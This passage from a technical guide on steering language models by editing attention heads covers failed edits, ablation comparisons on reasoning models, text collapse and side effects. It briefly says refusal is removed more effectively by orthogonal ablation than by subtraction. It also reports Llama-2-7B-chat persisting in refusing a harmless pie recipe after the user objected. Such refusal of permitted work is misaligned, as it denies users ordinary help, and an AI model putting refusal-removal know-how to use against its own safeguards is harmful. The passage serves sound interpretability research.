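Two other concepts, fear and love, also ended up close to the unsteered level, though for fear the score rose slightly at first.

When an edit does nothing, widening it step by step in this way is a good response. If the behaviour weakens gradually, that suggests it is spread over many heads, so editing only a few would not have been enough. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the behaviour suggests that the last heads added were backups. If editing even a large set of heads has no effect, feed-forward layers may carry the behaviour, and an edit to the residual stream is worth trying.

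An edit can also fail because it uses the wrong operation. Arditi offers a rough mental model, without claiming that it is right. Some features, such as sentiment, seem continuous and respond to a push in either direction. Others, such as refusal, seem to be either on or off, and removing them works better than pushing them backwards. On this view, if subtracting a vector fails to suppress an on-or-off behaviour, orthogonal ablation is worth trying before increasing the strength.

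### When different groups of heads give the same result

Mean ablation of the selected heads sometimes has an effect, but no more than ablating other heads. In a pilot study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, Park and colleagues tested heads by replacing their outputs with averages for each position and measuring accuracy on maths competition problems. Replacing five heads associated with reasoning lowered accuracy from about 60% to about 50%. Replacing five heads associated with the original model, before it learned to reason at length, had the same effect.

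They blame the reference prompts. Mean ablation works best as a test when the prompts share a template, so that a given position means the same thing in each prompt. Maths problems differ in length and content, so at the same position one solution may be setting up an equation while another is checking its result. An average over such different states may not resemble any of them. A single pilot also can't rule out that the two groups mattered equally.

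Park and colleagues therefore switched to zero ablation, which separated the groups more clearly. On the same kind of problems, accuracy was 66.2% before the edit, 59.0% without the reasoning heads and 53.0% without the original model's heads. Without a third group, associated with trivia questions, accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks, which looks more like a broken model than the loss of one skill. The clearer separation is not necessarily more accurate, because part of it may reflect how badly removing each group disrupts the model.

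Such comparisons can be noisy. In the larger 7B model, removing any one of the three groups raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to between 50.0% and 53.3%. All three comparisons use the same score for the unedited model, so one unluckily low baseline could explain all three gains.

For steering, the remedy is to make the contrastive prompts more similar in form while keeping their subjects varied, and to edit only positions that correspond across prompts, such as the last few tokens. If the selected heads still do no better than random ones, the experimenter should test both sets of heads on more prompts before concluding that the selection failed. With 50 prompts per set, a difference of ten percentage points can easily arise by chance.

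### When the text collapses or goes off topic

Collapse usually means the edit is too large, so the first remedy is to lower the strength or edit fewer heads. If the text breaks down abruptly as more heads are edited, the heads added last are worth checking. In Qwen, each extra per cent adds 16 heads, few enough to test by leaving them out of the edit one at a time. Leaving out one or two that the model can't do without may allow a strength that works well for the rest.

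If editing only a few heads at strength one breaks the text, the averages may come from the wrong positions, for example because the code included padding or failed to align prompts of different lengths. Excessive strength is not the cause in this case. If only the first words of the answer are damaged, leaving the last prompt token unedited may help, because an edit there affects the first word most directly.

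Off-topic text suggests a problem with what the inserted average contains or with the loss of what it replaced. If the answers drift towards the subject of the contrastive prompts, more varied pairs should help. If the answers are vague enough to fit almost any question, the edit has probably erased what the heads carried from the prompt. Difference-in-means steering and mean-centred ablation are the alternatives to try.

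A useful check is to ask the model two very different questions under the same edit. Nearly identical answers suggest that too little information from the prompt reaches the output. If the answers differ but both drift to the same unrelated subject, the average is the more likely cause.

### When unrelated prompts change

An edit can steer well and still change answers that it should leave alone. The edited heads may have other functions, so the experimenter can rank them by their effect on unrelated prompts and remove those with the largest effect from the set. With orthogonal ablation, the cause may instead be that ordinary outputs have a non-zero average along the direction, and centring the edit is then the better remedy. If neither helps, the experimenter can apply the edit only to requests that need it. This requires a classifier to recognise those requests, and its mistakes need testing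 too.

Side effects can also continue after the edit is off, because the steered answer stays in the conversation. Arditi reports a test of this on Llama-2-7B-chat, using a conversation that already contained a refusal to explain how to make a pie. The user objected that pies are harmless. With no intervention, the model apologised but declined to help with a pie high in calories, sugar or unhealthy fats, then offered some tips for a healthy one. Arditi says the model generally doubled down like this. An evaluation that stops after one answer would miss the effect, so evaluations should include a few follow-up questions with the edit switched off.
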